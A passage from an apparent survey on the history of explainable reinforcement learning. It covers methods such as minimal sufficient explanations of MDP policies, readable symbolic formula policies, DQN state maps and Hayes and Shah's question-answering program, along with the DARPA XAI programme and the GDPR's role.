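λ(s′) = δ(s′,s₀) + γ Σₛ p(s′|s,π(s)) λ(s)

Here δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the ways of arriving in s′ from the states that the agent visits. Multiplying each frequency by the reward in that state and adding up the results gives the value of the policy:

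V(s₀) = Σₛ λ(s) r(s)

This is the same number that dynamic programming produces, but now it comes with a list of what it consists of. Take the robot that has to choose between the wet floor and the long way round the pillar. Discounting each arrival to the moment when the reward comes in, we get:

| First move | Arrivals at the goal (+10) | Falls into the trap (−10) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, round the pillar | 0.59 | 0 | 5.90 |
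| East, over the wet floor | 0.72 | 0.18 | 7.20 − 1.80 = 5.40 |

The table shows what the Q-values did not, that the robot goes north because of the trap, even though going east brings more arrivals at the goal. In the other building, the floor is dry and the reward at the goal is only 6 for a robot that enters from the west. Going east there brings 0.90 arrivals with a reward of 6 each. The value is again 5.40, but the two buildings can now be told apart.

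The calculation requires the transition probabilities p, which a model-free learner doesn't have. Yau and colleagues later had their agents record expected counts of the same kind during training.

### How many sentences are enough?

An adviser who listed the frequency of every state would be no help to a student. Khan and colleagues therefore group together all states that bring the same reward, and call each group a scenario. One scenario might be "six electives passed by the end of the final term". They then fill in one of three sentence templates:

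1. The action is likely to lead to this scenario about λ times, which is higher (or lower) than for any other action. In their implementation, "higher" means at least twice as high as the next best.
2. The action is likely to lead to it about λ times, which is as high (or low) as for any other action.
3. The action is likely to lead to it about λ times.

The third template always applies, so there is always something to print. What remains is to decide how many sentences to show, and this is where their main idea comes in. An explanation is sufficient if the sentences in it prove that the recommended action is the best one. It is minimal if no smaller set would do. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, write the value of an explanation E as

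V(E) = Σ λᵢrᵢ (scenarios in E) + Σ λⱼr_min (all other scenarios)

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. Everything that the explanation leaves out counts as if it had turned out as badly as it could. The explanation is sufficient if V(E) is still greater than the Q-value of every other action.

Suppose the recommended action leads to three scenarios, which contribute 6, 3 and 1 to its value of 10. The second-best action is worth 7, and the lowest reward is 0. A sentence about the first scenario shows only that the recommended action is worth at least 6, which is less than 7. A sentence about the second raises that minimum to 9, so the program leaves out the third. If the lowest reward were −3, and the agent expected to meet each scenario once, the first two sentences would guarantee only 9 − 3 = 6, and the user would need all three.

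The program finds the smallest set by calculating the gain from including each scenario, λᵢ(rᵢ − r_min), and adding scenarios in descending order of gain until the explanation is sufficient. In the course-advising problem, the explanation needed one sentence for 134 of 182 states and two for the other 48. Closer decisions tended to need two sentences. The second-best action was worth an average of 81% of the best in states that needed two sentences, compared with 46% in states that needed one.

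Khan and colleagues also tried the method on an MDP for prompting people with dementia as they wash their hands, with explanations meant for the caregiver. None of 382 states needed more than six of the 19 possible sentences. But some of the sentences are odd. In one sample explanation, the best action is to do nothing, partly because this leads to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". To understand that number, a caregiver would have to know that it includes repeated visits and gives less weight to later ones.

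A sufficient explanation can also leave out the main reason for a choice. In an example from Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, there is a reward of 100 for passing six courses and another 100 for covering three areas:

| | Passing six courses | Covering three areas | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.67 | 0.95 | 162 |
| Second-best action | 0.25 | 0.68 | 93 |

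The areas alone contribute 95 to the value of the best action, which is more than 93, so one sentence about the areas is a minimal sufficient explanation. But the courses account for 42 points of the best action's 69-point lead, and the areas for only 27, so a student who asked "why not the other one?" would learn more from hearing about the courses. The method selects what contributes most to the recommended action's value, which may not be what most distinguishes that action from the alternative.

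There is a similar problem with dangers. A scenario with the lowest possible reward always has a gain of zero, so a minimal explanation never includes the worst outcome that the action avoids, which for the robot going round the pillar is the trap. Khan and colleagues consider this information implicit, since the best action rarely leads to a dead end, but the user sees only the sentences that the program selects. A designer can avoid the problem by treating the goal and the trap as separate sources of reward. "Not in the trap" then becomes a scenario with a reward above the minimum for its source, and the robot's explanation has to include it. Reward decomposition, a later method that adopted the idea of minimal sufficiency, is also based on dividing up the reward in this way.

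### What 37 students thought of it

Khan and colleagues showed the course recommendations to 37 computer science students. Each student saw five recommendations, three with generated explanations and two with explanations like those human advisers give. The generated explanations used friendlier wording than the bare templates. In a sample that Poupart and colleagues present, a pair of courses leads to six completed electives "with about 79% chance" rather than "about 0.79 times".

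The students' answers about the generated explanations make up 111 ratings, three from each student.

| Answer | Ratings out of 111 |
|---|---|
| Could understand the explanation without other information | 65 (59%) |
| Believed that it was accurate | 84 (76%) |
| Wanted information beyond what it gave | 77 (69%) |
| Got extra information that helped them decide | 79 (71%) |

In 26 cases the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of these the explanation changed the student's mind. Most of the other disagreements were about things the MDP left out, such as the student's interests, career plans and tolerance for hard courses. Advisers who looked at the system made the same complaint. They thought the system would be most useful to students who were doing badly, because it would draw their attention to requirements they might not meet.

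The students also compared the generated explanations with the advisers'. 57% found the two together most convincing, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the generated one alone. This test wasn't very demanding, because students could choose both without giving anything up. For ease of understanding, 65% preferred the adviser's explanation alone.

These ratings show that students liked having the explanations and that many felt they could follow them, but not that they understood the policy. Testing their understanding would have meant asking them, for example, what the program would recommend if they failed one of the courses, and comparing their answers with those of students who had seen only the recommendations. Nobody checked whether the students went on to choose better courses, either. The nine changes of mind are also hard to interpret. The recommendations were optimal only according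 to a model that did not include the students' interests, so some of those students may have been right the first time.

The students' questions were at least as informative as their ratings. Many wanted to know how often other courses would lead to the same outcome, and they kept asking why one option was better than another, especially when they already preferred one. Khan and colleagues responded by filling in the same sentences for the student's preferred action, so that the student could compare it with the recommended one. That helps, but the program still chooses the topics based on the recommended action, so in the example with 162 and 93 it would compare the areas and skip the courses.

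### Proof or persuasion?

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, at the University of Kentucky, also used an MDP to advise students, but doubted that students needed a proof of optimality. Their paper, *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts the "most coverage" approach of Khan and colleagues with their own "most convincing" approach. They argue that people are bad at reasoning with probabilities and give too much weight to the near future. So their program describes the benefits of a course in terms of what the student could do next, and replaces numbers with words such as "likely" (above 0.5) and "very likely" (above 0.8).

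To find those benefits, the program looks two courses ahead. For each course the student might take next term, it calculates how valuable that course would be after the recommended one and after each of the alternatives. It then counts the alternatives that would be better preparation, and the explanation features the future courses with the lowest counts. In one example, the recommended course is program design. No alternative prepares a student better for software engineering or discrete mathematics, so the explanation mentions these two first. One alternative is better preparation for algorithms, so algorithms comes afterwards as an additional benefit.

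The program adds evidence from past students, based on 2,693 grades of 955 people. In the paper's made-up example, 130 of the 200 students who had done well in introductory programming (65%) also did well in program design, compared with 300 of all 650 who took it (46%). The program would then display a message to a student with a good grade in programming that a good grade in program design is more likely. It can choose whichever statistics make the strongest case.

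Dodson and colleagues openly call the results arguments rather than explanations, because an argument is meant to convince somebody who doesn't yet agree. The statements are all true of the model or the data, but a program that selects them for their effect could make a weak recommendation sound as good as a strong one. Khan's condition at least rules out a "sufficient" explanation of an inferior action. Which approach serves students better is an empirical question. In 2011 the Kentucky group had only tried the system informally on computer science students. They had approval for a larger study comparing the two approaches, and wrote that they had not wanted to present "a token user study". *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013) presented a later version and still gave trust as the reason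 for using plain language.

All these systems explain a policy by reference to a model that users are supposed to accept. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't justify the transition probabilities or the rewards, only the action that follows from them. They also see this as the reason expert systems had explanations long before MDPs did. An expert has to check the rules of a program like MYCIN because they may be wrong, but nobody has to check the laws of probability, so for a long time there seemed to be little to explain in an MDP. The input does need checking, and with millions of states it had become impossible to check by eye. Their explanations show a designer which parts of the model a decision depends on. With a learned policy there may be no such input to inspect, and Khan and colleagues left RL to future work.

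### Readable by accident

Researchers in RL meanwhile had their own reasons to use rules and trees. One was generalisation, which means applying what an agent has learned to situations it has never met. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stack blocks. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, and a table of Q-values needs separate entries for each arrangement. An agent that relies on such a table can't apply what it learned about three blocks to a problem with four.

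Džeroski and colleagues described the blocks by their relations, such as "A is on B" or "there is nothing on top of A", and stored the Q-values in a decision tree that tests these relations. A policy for getting block A onto block B could then be "if anything is on top of A or B, move the topmost block to the floor; otherwise put A on B". This works for ten blocks as well as for three, and anybody can read it. They wanted agents that could carry over what they had learned to new goals and larger problems, and the readability was a side effect.

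Ron Sun and colleagues extracted rules from learning agents because they were interested in human psychology. People often learn to do something before they can say how they do it, and Sun's CLARION model imitates this with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network learns Q-values by trial and error. When an action turns out well, the program adds a rule to the upper level of the form "in this situation, do that". The program makes the rule more general if the rule keeps working and narrows it if it fails. In one task, the agent learned to steer through a simulated minefield, as human volunteers also did. The rules were supposed to correspond to what a person could put into words, and they also helped the agent to learn, but neither use required a user to read them.

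Tree-based RL is the clearest example of a method that looks readable but isn't. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel published fitted Q iteration with trees in 2005. The method uses a fixed batch of recorded experience. For each recorded step, the program calculates a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), from its current estimates. It then trains a model to predict these targets from the states and actions, uses the model to calculate better targets, and repeats. The models that worked best were ensembles, which average the predictions of many regression trees. A person can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but not the average of dozens of large ones. In 2012, Ernst and Wehenkel, writing with Maes and Fonteneau, listed ensembles of regression trees alongside neural networks as structures that make policies a black box, in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*. When later researchers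 used trees to show policies to people, the trees were surrogates, usually a single tree with a limit on its size.

### Policies of six symbols

The 2012 paper is different because readability is its stated aim. Maes and colleagues suspected that RL had trouble leaving the laboratory partly because its policies were opaque. People who are unsure of their model will want to check a policy before they trust it, and in medicine they may be obliged to understand it. Maes and colleagues were surprised by how little the RL community had done to make policies readable. In their review of related work, they credit researchers who select relevant variables or discover useful features with "first steps" towards readable solutions, but they include nothing by the groups that had been explaining MDPs to operators and students.

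They began by defining what they meant. A policy is readable, in a given language, if it takes few symbols to write down in that language. Their language consists of formulas made from the variables of the task, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and simple operations such as addition, division, square root and maximum. In each state the agent calculates the formula for every available action and takes the action with the highest result, just as it would with Q-values. The search then goes as follows:

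1. List every formula with up to five or six symbols.
2. Compare their choices on a sample of states, and keep only the shortest of those that always choose alike. In one task, this reduced 106,856 formulas to 907 different policies.
3. Try out the remaining policies in a simulator, and give more trials to those that have done well or have had few trials so far.
4. After a fixed number of trials, pick the policy with the best average return.

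In the simplest task, the agent pushes a moving point left (a = −1) or right (a = 1). The best formula was −a(y + v), where y is the position and v the velocity. The agent chooses the action that makes this value largest, so it pushes left when y + v is positive and right when it is negative. This policy is very easy to read, and it scored slightly higher than a planner that searched every sequence of ten moves (5.642 against 5.622).

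For five harder tasks, the table compares the best formula of up to six symbols with the same kind of planner and with the tree ensembles of fitted Q iteration. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score on the bicycle task is 0.

| Task | Ten-move planner | Best formula | Fitted Q iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going left or right | 60.45 | 64.32 | 64.3 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −0.116 | 0.282 | 0.29 |
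| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 0.0001 | 0.0157 | 0.0447 |
| Balancing a bicycle | – | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduling HIV treatment | 3.02 billion | 3.74 billion | 4.16 billion |

The formulas did surprisingly well, and on the bicycle problem, using a readable policy did not reduce performance. As Maes and colleagues point out, the comparison somewhat favors the formulas, because the search for them could use the simulator without limit, while fitted Q iteration had only a fixed sample.

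Except in the left-or-right task, the formulas in this table also use the simulator when the agent acts, because they contain variables from the next state. The agent has to simulate each action one step ahead before it can choose. For HIV treatment, the best formula that used only the patient's current state scored about 5 million, compared with 3.74 billion for √E′ / ln(T₁′). A doctor could remember the higher-scoring formula but couldn't apply it without a computer model of the patient.

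In this formula, E′ and T₁′ are the next concentrations of the immune cells that respond to the infection and the healthy cells that the virus attacks, respectively. Maes and colleagues interpret the policy as strengthening the immune response without providing too many new targets for the virus. This sounds plausible, but it is still their own reading of why the policy works. It does describe a formula that reproduces the policy exactly, unlike the captions that people wrote for saliency maps.

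They offer no such interpretation for the bicycle, where the optimal formula was 1/(7 − θ̇′/ω̇′). This formula compares how fast the handlebars are turning with how fast the bicycle is tilting. By their definition it is as readable as any other formula of six symbols, but few people could say what the 7 is for, or predict from the formula when the rider will lean. Counting symbols is convenient because a program can do it, but the experiments involved no users, so they could not show whether the count matches what people find readable.

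### Showing a teacher what a robot is about to do

Six years earlier, in 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had run experiments in which people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in an on-screen kitchen. Sophie learned by Q-learning, and the teachers gave rewards with a mouse. The algorithm treats a reward as a judgment of what the agent has just done, but many teachers also used rewards to encourage what they wanted Sophie to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore gave teachers a separate way to direct Sophie's attention to an object, such as the bowl or the spoon.

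They also made Sophie's learning visible. Before acting, the robot looked at the object it was going to use. If several actions seemed about equally good, it looked from one object to another, so the teacher could see that it had no clear favourite. People responded by giving more guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't. The glances are a very simple explanation, local and without words, but they came from the estimates of an agent that was learning by trial and error, and a layperson could use them. The glances couldn't convey why Sophie preferred one object to another, or what it expected to happen after picking it up, but the teachers could manage without that because they already knew how to bake a cake.

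## Why did the field form only after 2016?

Trainee power-plant operators and Waterloo students had read explanations of policies years before deep RL, but no research field grew out of that work. After 2016, one formed within about four years. Researchers borrowed tools from work on classifiers almost as soon as those tools existed, so technical obstacles don't explain the delay. The remaining possible causes are historical: agents became more opaque, more people had reason to ask about them, a large funder began supporting the work, and a new law seemed to require explanations. These changes came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects, but counter-examples limit how much each can explain.

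### Agents that nobody could read

When a problem had too many states for a table, RL researchers used to rely mostly on linear functions. An engineer chooses some features of the state, such as "distance to the goal" and "next to a wet floor", and the program learns a weight for each. The Q-value is the weighted sum of the features, so anybody can read from the weights how much being next to a wet floor lowers it.

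The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 and described more fully in 2015, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, without hand-chosen features. Its last hidden layer alone produces 512 numbers with no assigned meaning. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) was one of the first attempts to look inside such a network. It uses the game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for air, to illustrate why a linear function would not be enough. Surfacing refills the tank if the submarine has picked up a diver, but otherwise costs a life. Only a few pixels show whether it has a diver, so two almost identical screens can require opposite actions.

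Zahavy and colleagues wanted to see which screens the network itself treated as similar. Their method has four steps:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record the 512 numbers for each of 120,000 game states.
2. Compress the numbers and draw a map with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together.
3. Colour the map by things people understand, such as the player's position or the number of lives left. Clicking on a point shows the screen and a saliency map.
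4. Look for clusters that the agent enters and leaves at clear points, and work out what it is doing there.

They also automated part of this by turning the clusters into the states of a much smaller decision process. Ordinary clustering assumes that data points are independent, but an agent's states are not, so they compared each state together with its neighbours in time. Suppose three successive states have the values 2, 6 and 2 on some feature, and the cluster centres are 1 and 7. The middle state alone is closer to 7. But the squared distances of all three states add up to 27 for the centre at 1 and 51 for the centre at 7, so the middle state is assigned to the cluster centred at 1, along with its neighbours. The program then estimates how long the agent remains in each cluster, where it goes next and how much reward it collects on the way.

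Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQN had organised the states into a hierarchy by itself, which RL researchers had mostly done by hand until then. They used the maps to describe policies for three games and to suggest ways of debugging them. The user of these maps is a researcher with time to study them. People also had to name the features and write code to extract them from each game.

Zahavy and colleagues thought RL had few tools for looking inside agents because most of its functions had been linear. This fits the timing well, but opaque agents had existed for about two decades without prompting a field. Their paper mentions TD-Gammon, a neural network from 1992 that learned backgammon, and the tree ensembles of 2005 were also black boxes. Opaque agents were less common then, partly because networks were often unstable when learning Q-values, a problem that DQN's training method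 reduced. After 2015, opaque agents became the most successful ones, and many people were building them.

A policy also did not have to be opaque to need explaining. Khan and colleagues explained a course-advising policy whose model was fully explicit, because nobody could check the 117 million states by eye.

### Scores instead of users

An agent that plays Atari games has no users. Researchers can show that a new algorithm is better by reporting the agent's score, without knowing how the agent plays. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) reports that many papers judge an agent by its average return, and that RL had spread much more slowly to real systems than to simulated ones.

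"Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning" lists nine obstacles to practical use, including system operators' wish to understand the policy. Operators need reassurance about what a controller is trying to do, especially when it has found a method they didn't expect, and after a failure they need to know where the error came from. Knowing a policy's average performance is also not enough, because a factory needs a policy that works on every robot, and a high average can hide one robot that keeps breaking things.

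Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also propose a test problem, a simulated humanoid that faces all nine difficulties. For most of the difficulties, they give a formula, such as the number of times the agent breaks each safety rule. For explainability, they leave the simulation unchanged and the evaluation to people. That is probably the right choice, but it makes explanation an awkward goal for researchers who compare algorithms on shared benchmarks.

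Researchers who entered the field after 2016 seem to have been responding to users they expected to have once agents that could beat champions at Go were put to use outside the laboratory. The field's growth mostly didn't follow the arrival of actual users, as it should have if a lack of users had held it back. Bekkemoen lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2022 whose agents learn a readable policy directly, and at least 10 of them used textbook exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart or getting an underpowered car up a hill. Bekkemoen also complains that researchers often test on games and toy problems, and asks them to state whom their explanations are for. The groups in Mexico and Waterloo had real users but attracted few followers.

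### If the reward is known, what is left to explain?

Another possible cause is the common assumption that an RL agent needs no explanation if its reward is known. On this view, the designer specified the reward, so anything the agent does can be explained as collecting it. It is impossible to say how many researchers held back for this reason, but the assumption is tempting, and the reward sometimes does explain the behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues understood why the Ms. Pac-Man agent ignored ghosts as soon as they looked at the rewards and found no penalty for being caught.

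The reward usually explains only part of an agent's behaviour. The robot's detour round the pillar also depends on how slippery the floor is and on the discount factor. Even an explanation that includes all three holds only if the agent has learned correctly, which Yau and colleagues' overcautious blackjack agent had not.

The known reward may not even be the one that the agent received. To keep training stable across games with different scoring, DQN's designers limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so an event worth 100 points counts no more than an event worth 1. Someone who explained the agent's behaviour by the points on the screen would wrongly assume that it was trained to prefer the 100-point event.

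Outside games, the reward is typically a compromise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe system owners who don't have a clear idea of what they want to optimise, and who discover further requirements once an agent has been trained on one measure. The resulting reward is often a weighted sum:

r(s,a) = α₁r₁(s,a) + α₂r₂(s,a) + …

Here each r is a separate goal, such as saving time or saving energy, and each α is its weight. Suppose both weights are 1. A delivery robot that loses 2 for time and 8 for energy has a return of −10, and so does one that loses 8 for time and 2 for energy. The total doesn't show which trade-off the policy makes, even to someone who knows the formula, so Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

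### What DARPA paid for

Milani and colleagues trace the surge of interest in XRL to a programme on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), already included RL, although Milani and colleagues write that the programme expanded to RL from a narrower focus on supervised learning. The call covers two problem areas, classifying events in data such as video and learning policies for a simulated autonomous system.

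The call also specifies a user, a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how and when to use it in future missions, possibly under conditions its designers did not foresee. DARPA was more interested in the higher-level decisions that such an operator has to manage than in how an agent controls its motors. Each development team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations.

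Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe what the agency funded. Of the 11 development teams, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous agents and three on both. These are the six that worked on agents:

| Lead organisation | Data analysis too? | Where the agents acted | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | yes | driving simulators, StarCraft II | explanations chosen with a model of the user's beliefs |
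| Charles River Analytics | yes | Atari games, StarCraft II | a story based on cause and effect |
| University of California, Los Angeles | yes | household robot in virtual reality, driving game | how parts combine, what causes what, and what a decision is worth |
| Oregon State University | no | strategy games | pictures and text for people who test agents |
| Palo Alto Research Center | no | simulated drone | terms agreed between user and system |
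| Carnegie Mellon University | no | standard RL tasks, service robots, the electrical grid | readable policies, and explanations of opaque ones |

The funding was large for a subject that hardly existed. Charles River Analytics says its four-year contract was worth nearly $8 million, though this also paid for work on recognising pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon's stated aim was to create a new discipline of explainable RL. Milani and colleagues worked there, so they were well placed to see the programme's influence but perhaps also inclined to give it much weight.

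DARPA's funding can't have started the research, because the paper by Zahavy and colleagues dates from February 2016, six months before DARPA's call, and was supported by an institute funded by Intel. DARPA's influence is easier to see in the field's vocabulary and standard of proof. Bekkemoen credits the programme with popularising the term "XAI". Gunning and Aha explain that the word "explainable" reflects an interest in the psychology of explanation, and that teams had to measure whether explanations helped people. Their evaluation plan includes comparing users who receive full explanations with others who receive partial ones or none. Users would have to predict what the system will do, perform a task with it and rate their satisfaction. Evaluations in the 2000s were rarely this demanding.

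*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), in which Druce, Niehaus and colleagues look back on their work on the Charles River project, reports that many RL agents that seemed to perform very well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. An explanation can reveal an agent's reasons only if the agent has reasons that hold up beyond the situations it trained in, and it was doubtful that many of these agents did.

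### What the GDPR did and did not require

Papers on XRL often mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the European Union adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) write in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* that Article 22 requires accountability from all AI that affects human lives. They conclude that users of an RL agent must be able to learn the reason for any of its actions. Bekkemoen similarly refers to a right to explanations of all automated decisions.

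Both readings are too broad. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. Where such decisions are allowed, the person is generally entitled to have a human step in and to contest the outcome. The article doesn't mention explanations, but a recital does, which helps to interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions give people a right to have an individual decision explained. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

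An agent that plays Breakout or teaches a simulated body to walk makes no such decisions, so the law did not apply to most of the agents that researchers were explaining. Coppens and colleagues tested their method on a Super Mario game. They also imagine RL helping to plan a response to an epidemic by allocating vaccines and closing schools. People would have good reason to reject a black-box plan, but officials would presumably decide whether to adopt it, so the decision would not be solely automated.

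The GDPR therefore could not have forced anyone to explain an Atari player, though it probably gave researchers and reviewers a reason to take explanation seriously. Much of the public concern also came from outside RL. Bekkemoen's examples of why XRL is needed include US software for predicting reoffending, which journalists accused of racial bias, and an image classifier that could recognise pictures by a watermark. Neither system was an RL agent. XRL researchers adopted concerns about classifiers, along with some of the tools for explaining them.

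### Counting the papers

In 2020 Puiutta and Veith knew of no earlier overview of XRL. A year later Heuillet and colleagues still called it a relatively new subfield, in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Overviews then appeared quickly. Bekkemoen's comparison of them includes a survey by Alharin and colleagues, also from 2020, and one by Glanois and colleagues on readable policies. These are some of the general surveys, with the number of works each covered:

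| Survey | Year | Works covered |
|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 2020 | 15 |
| Alharin and colleagues | 2020 | 53 |
| Heuillet and colleagues | 2021 | 19 |
| Krajna and colleagues | 2022 | 28 |
| Milani and colleagues | 2022 | 49 |
| Glanois and colleagues | 2022 | 119 |
| Bekkemoen | 2023 | 189 |
| Saulières | 2026 | more than 250 |

The counts in the last column depend on what each author was looking for, so the rise from 15 works to more than 250 in six years shouldn't be read as a growth curve. Two surveys from 2020 differ by a factor of more than three, and three from 2022 by a factor of four. Milani and colleagues found 92 papers that met their criteria and chose 49 of them as a representative sample. Bekkemoen left out agents that learn in groups and papers where readability was a by-product, while Saulières included some papers of the second kind. Saulières's survey came out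 in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024.

Counting papers by year within one survey is safer. Bekkemoen sorts the 189 studies into categories, which gives 199 entries because some studies fit more than one. The four groups below account for 139 entries, and the rest belong to smaller groups of post hoc methods.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
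| Readable policies learned directly | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Explanations built into the agent | 3 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Post hoc, important features | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Post hoc, surrogate policies | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Total of these groups | 5 | 14 | 23 | 23 | 46 | 28 |

The count rose ninefold from 2017 to 2021, but this table can't show when the field began, because Bekkemoen started the search in 2017. Bekkemoen chose that year partly because there were few earlier studies and other reviews had covered them, and partly because DARPA launched its programme then. The count before 2017 would be close to zero whatever researchers had been doing, so using it to argue that DARPA started the field would be circular.

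Saulières's survey supports Bekkemoen's impression that there was little to find before 2017, and it is a better test because it set no starting year. Of the nearly 90 works it lists that learn readable policies or build surrogates, only eight appeared before 2017, the earliest in 2001. Three appeared in 2017, eight in 2018 and 20 in 2019, so more than twice as many appeared in 2019 as in the 16 years up to 2016. The numbers fall to ten in 2022 and four in each of the next two years, but that may well be because Saulières relied heavily on earlier surveys, which could not include later work.

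Saulières's list also favors recent work. Most of the surveys behind it looked for recent papers, and the additional search used words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", which authors in 2005 had less reason to put in a title. RL itself was also expanding, which affects all these counts. If there were ten times as many papers on RL, we would expect more papers on explaining it even if researchers' interest in explanation had stayed the same. None of the figures here is a share of all RL papers, so they show that XRL grew but not that it grew faster than RL as a whole.

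The timing of the field's take-off in 2018 and 2019 also doesn't help much in choosing between the possible causes, because by then DQN was a few years old, DARPA's teams were in their first and second years, and the GDPR had just come into force.

### Where the researchers came from

XRL brought together researchers who had previously gone to different conferences. Khan and colleagues had presented their explanations to planning researchers, while Thomaz and Breazeal's experiments with Sophie came from research on how people interact with robots. By 2021, Coppens and colleagues note, the main conferences on machine learning, artificial intelligence, planning and human-computer interaction had held workshops on making intelligent systems understandable. DARPA had encouraged contact between fields by asking for proposals that combined machine learning with interface design, and by paying a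 separate team to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation.

These communities had different users in mind. Visualisation researchers built interactive displays such as DQNViz, which lets developers follow how an agent's Q-values and actions change during training. Bekkemoen describes it as the first such system designed specifically for RL, and its makers worked with deep-learning experts. Roboticists wanted people to be able to work alongside a machine, and their literature on explainable robots overlaps with XRL but has its own reviews. The Oregon State team based its interface on a theory of how people forage for information, so that users could find the few useful explanations among thousands of decisions. Planning researchers contributed agents that use a planner to choose a sequence of named sub-tasks and RL to learn how to carry out each one, so people can read the plan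 even when they can't interpret the learned skills.

Machine learning nevertheless supplied most of the methods. In Bekkemoen's review, the two largest types of explanation are important features, with 41 entries, and surrogate policies, with 34. Both closely resemble methods for explaining classifiers. Coppens and colleagues found that ideas for explaining RL were few and often borrowed. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly criticises Heuillet and colleagues' division into intrinsic and post hoc methods for coming straight from general XAI and having nothing to do with RL.

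The literature has since split into specialities. *Awesome Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an online list that accompanies Bekkemoen's review, includes two surveys from 2024, one of counterfactual explanations and the other of explanations that cover a whole policy. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work from 2017 onwards with an emphasis on evaluation by people. Puiutta and Veith had already observed in 2020 that XRL methods often ignored the human side and made little use of psychology or philosophy, even though the stated aim of most of the work was to help people understand agents.

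## What did users ask, and how did the first methods answer?

Several of the first XRL methods started from a question that a person might ask, though the complaint that XRL neglected people is fair for much of the field. Depending on the question, researchers had to list the states in which an agent takes a given action, simulate actions it didn't take, or break down the reward it expects.

### "When do you do this?"

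Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, aimed to help people who work alongside robots. They point out that even a colleague who can read a robot's code may learn little from it about how the robot will behave. Their program answers questions of the form "When do you do …?", "What do you do when …?" and "Why didn't you do …?" It needs only the action the robot takes in each state, so it works for hand-written controllers, tables of Q-values and deep RL.

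The programmer supplies a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no descriptions of a state, and a small classifier that detects each one. The robot in the building with the wet floor is simple enough to show what happens next. Suppose its programmer has named four predicates:

| Square | West column? | North row? | East column? | Wet floor? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | no | no | north |
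| Centre-west | yes | no | no | no | north |
| North-west | yes | yes | no | no | east |
| North-middle | no | yes | no | no | east |
| North-east | no | yes | yes | no | south |
| Centre-east | no | no | yes | no | south |
| Wet floor | no | no | no | yes | east |

Somebody asks, "When do you go east?" The program then does the following:

1. It separates the three states in which the robot goes east from the other four.
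2. It looks for the shortest logical formula that is true of all three and false of the other four. For this it uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges rows that differ in a single predicate. The north-west and north-middle squares differ only in whether they are in the west column, so that predicate drops out.
3. It puts the formula into a sentence template.

The answer is "I go east when I am in the north row and not in the east column, or when I am on the wet floor." This is correct and complete, and it covers the wet floor, where the robot never goes by itself. The question "What do you do when you are on the wet floor?" is easier to answer, because the program looks up the states that fit the description and lists the actions.

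The third question gets a much worse answer. If somebody asks why the robot didn't go east from the start, the program compares the start with the three squares where the robot does go east. One of the two shortest answers is "because I am not in the north row and not on the wet floor". The person could already see that, and wanted to hear about the trap. The other answer, that the robot is in the west column but not in the north row, is no better. Van der Waa and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, saying that the method finds predicates that tend to occur with an action but doesn't explain the action in terms of rewards or what happens next.

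They also expected the lists of predicates to become unreadable in larger problems, and later experiments supported this. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method to teams of agents. Each extra agent adds its own copy of every predicate, and Quine–McCluskey's running time can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. The adapted program answered a "when" question in 0.07 seconds with three simulated rescue robots, but with four it had not finished after an hour.

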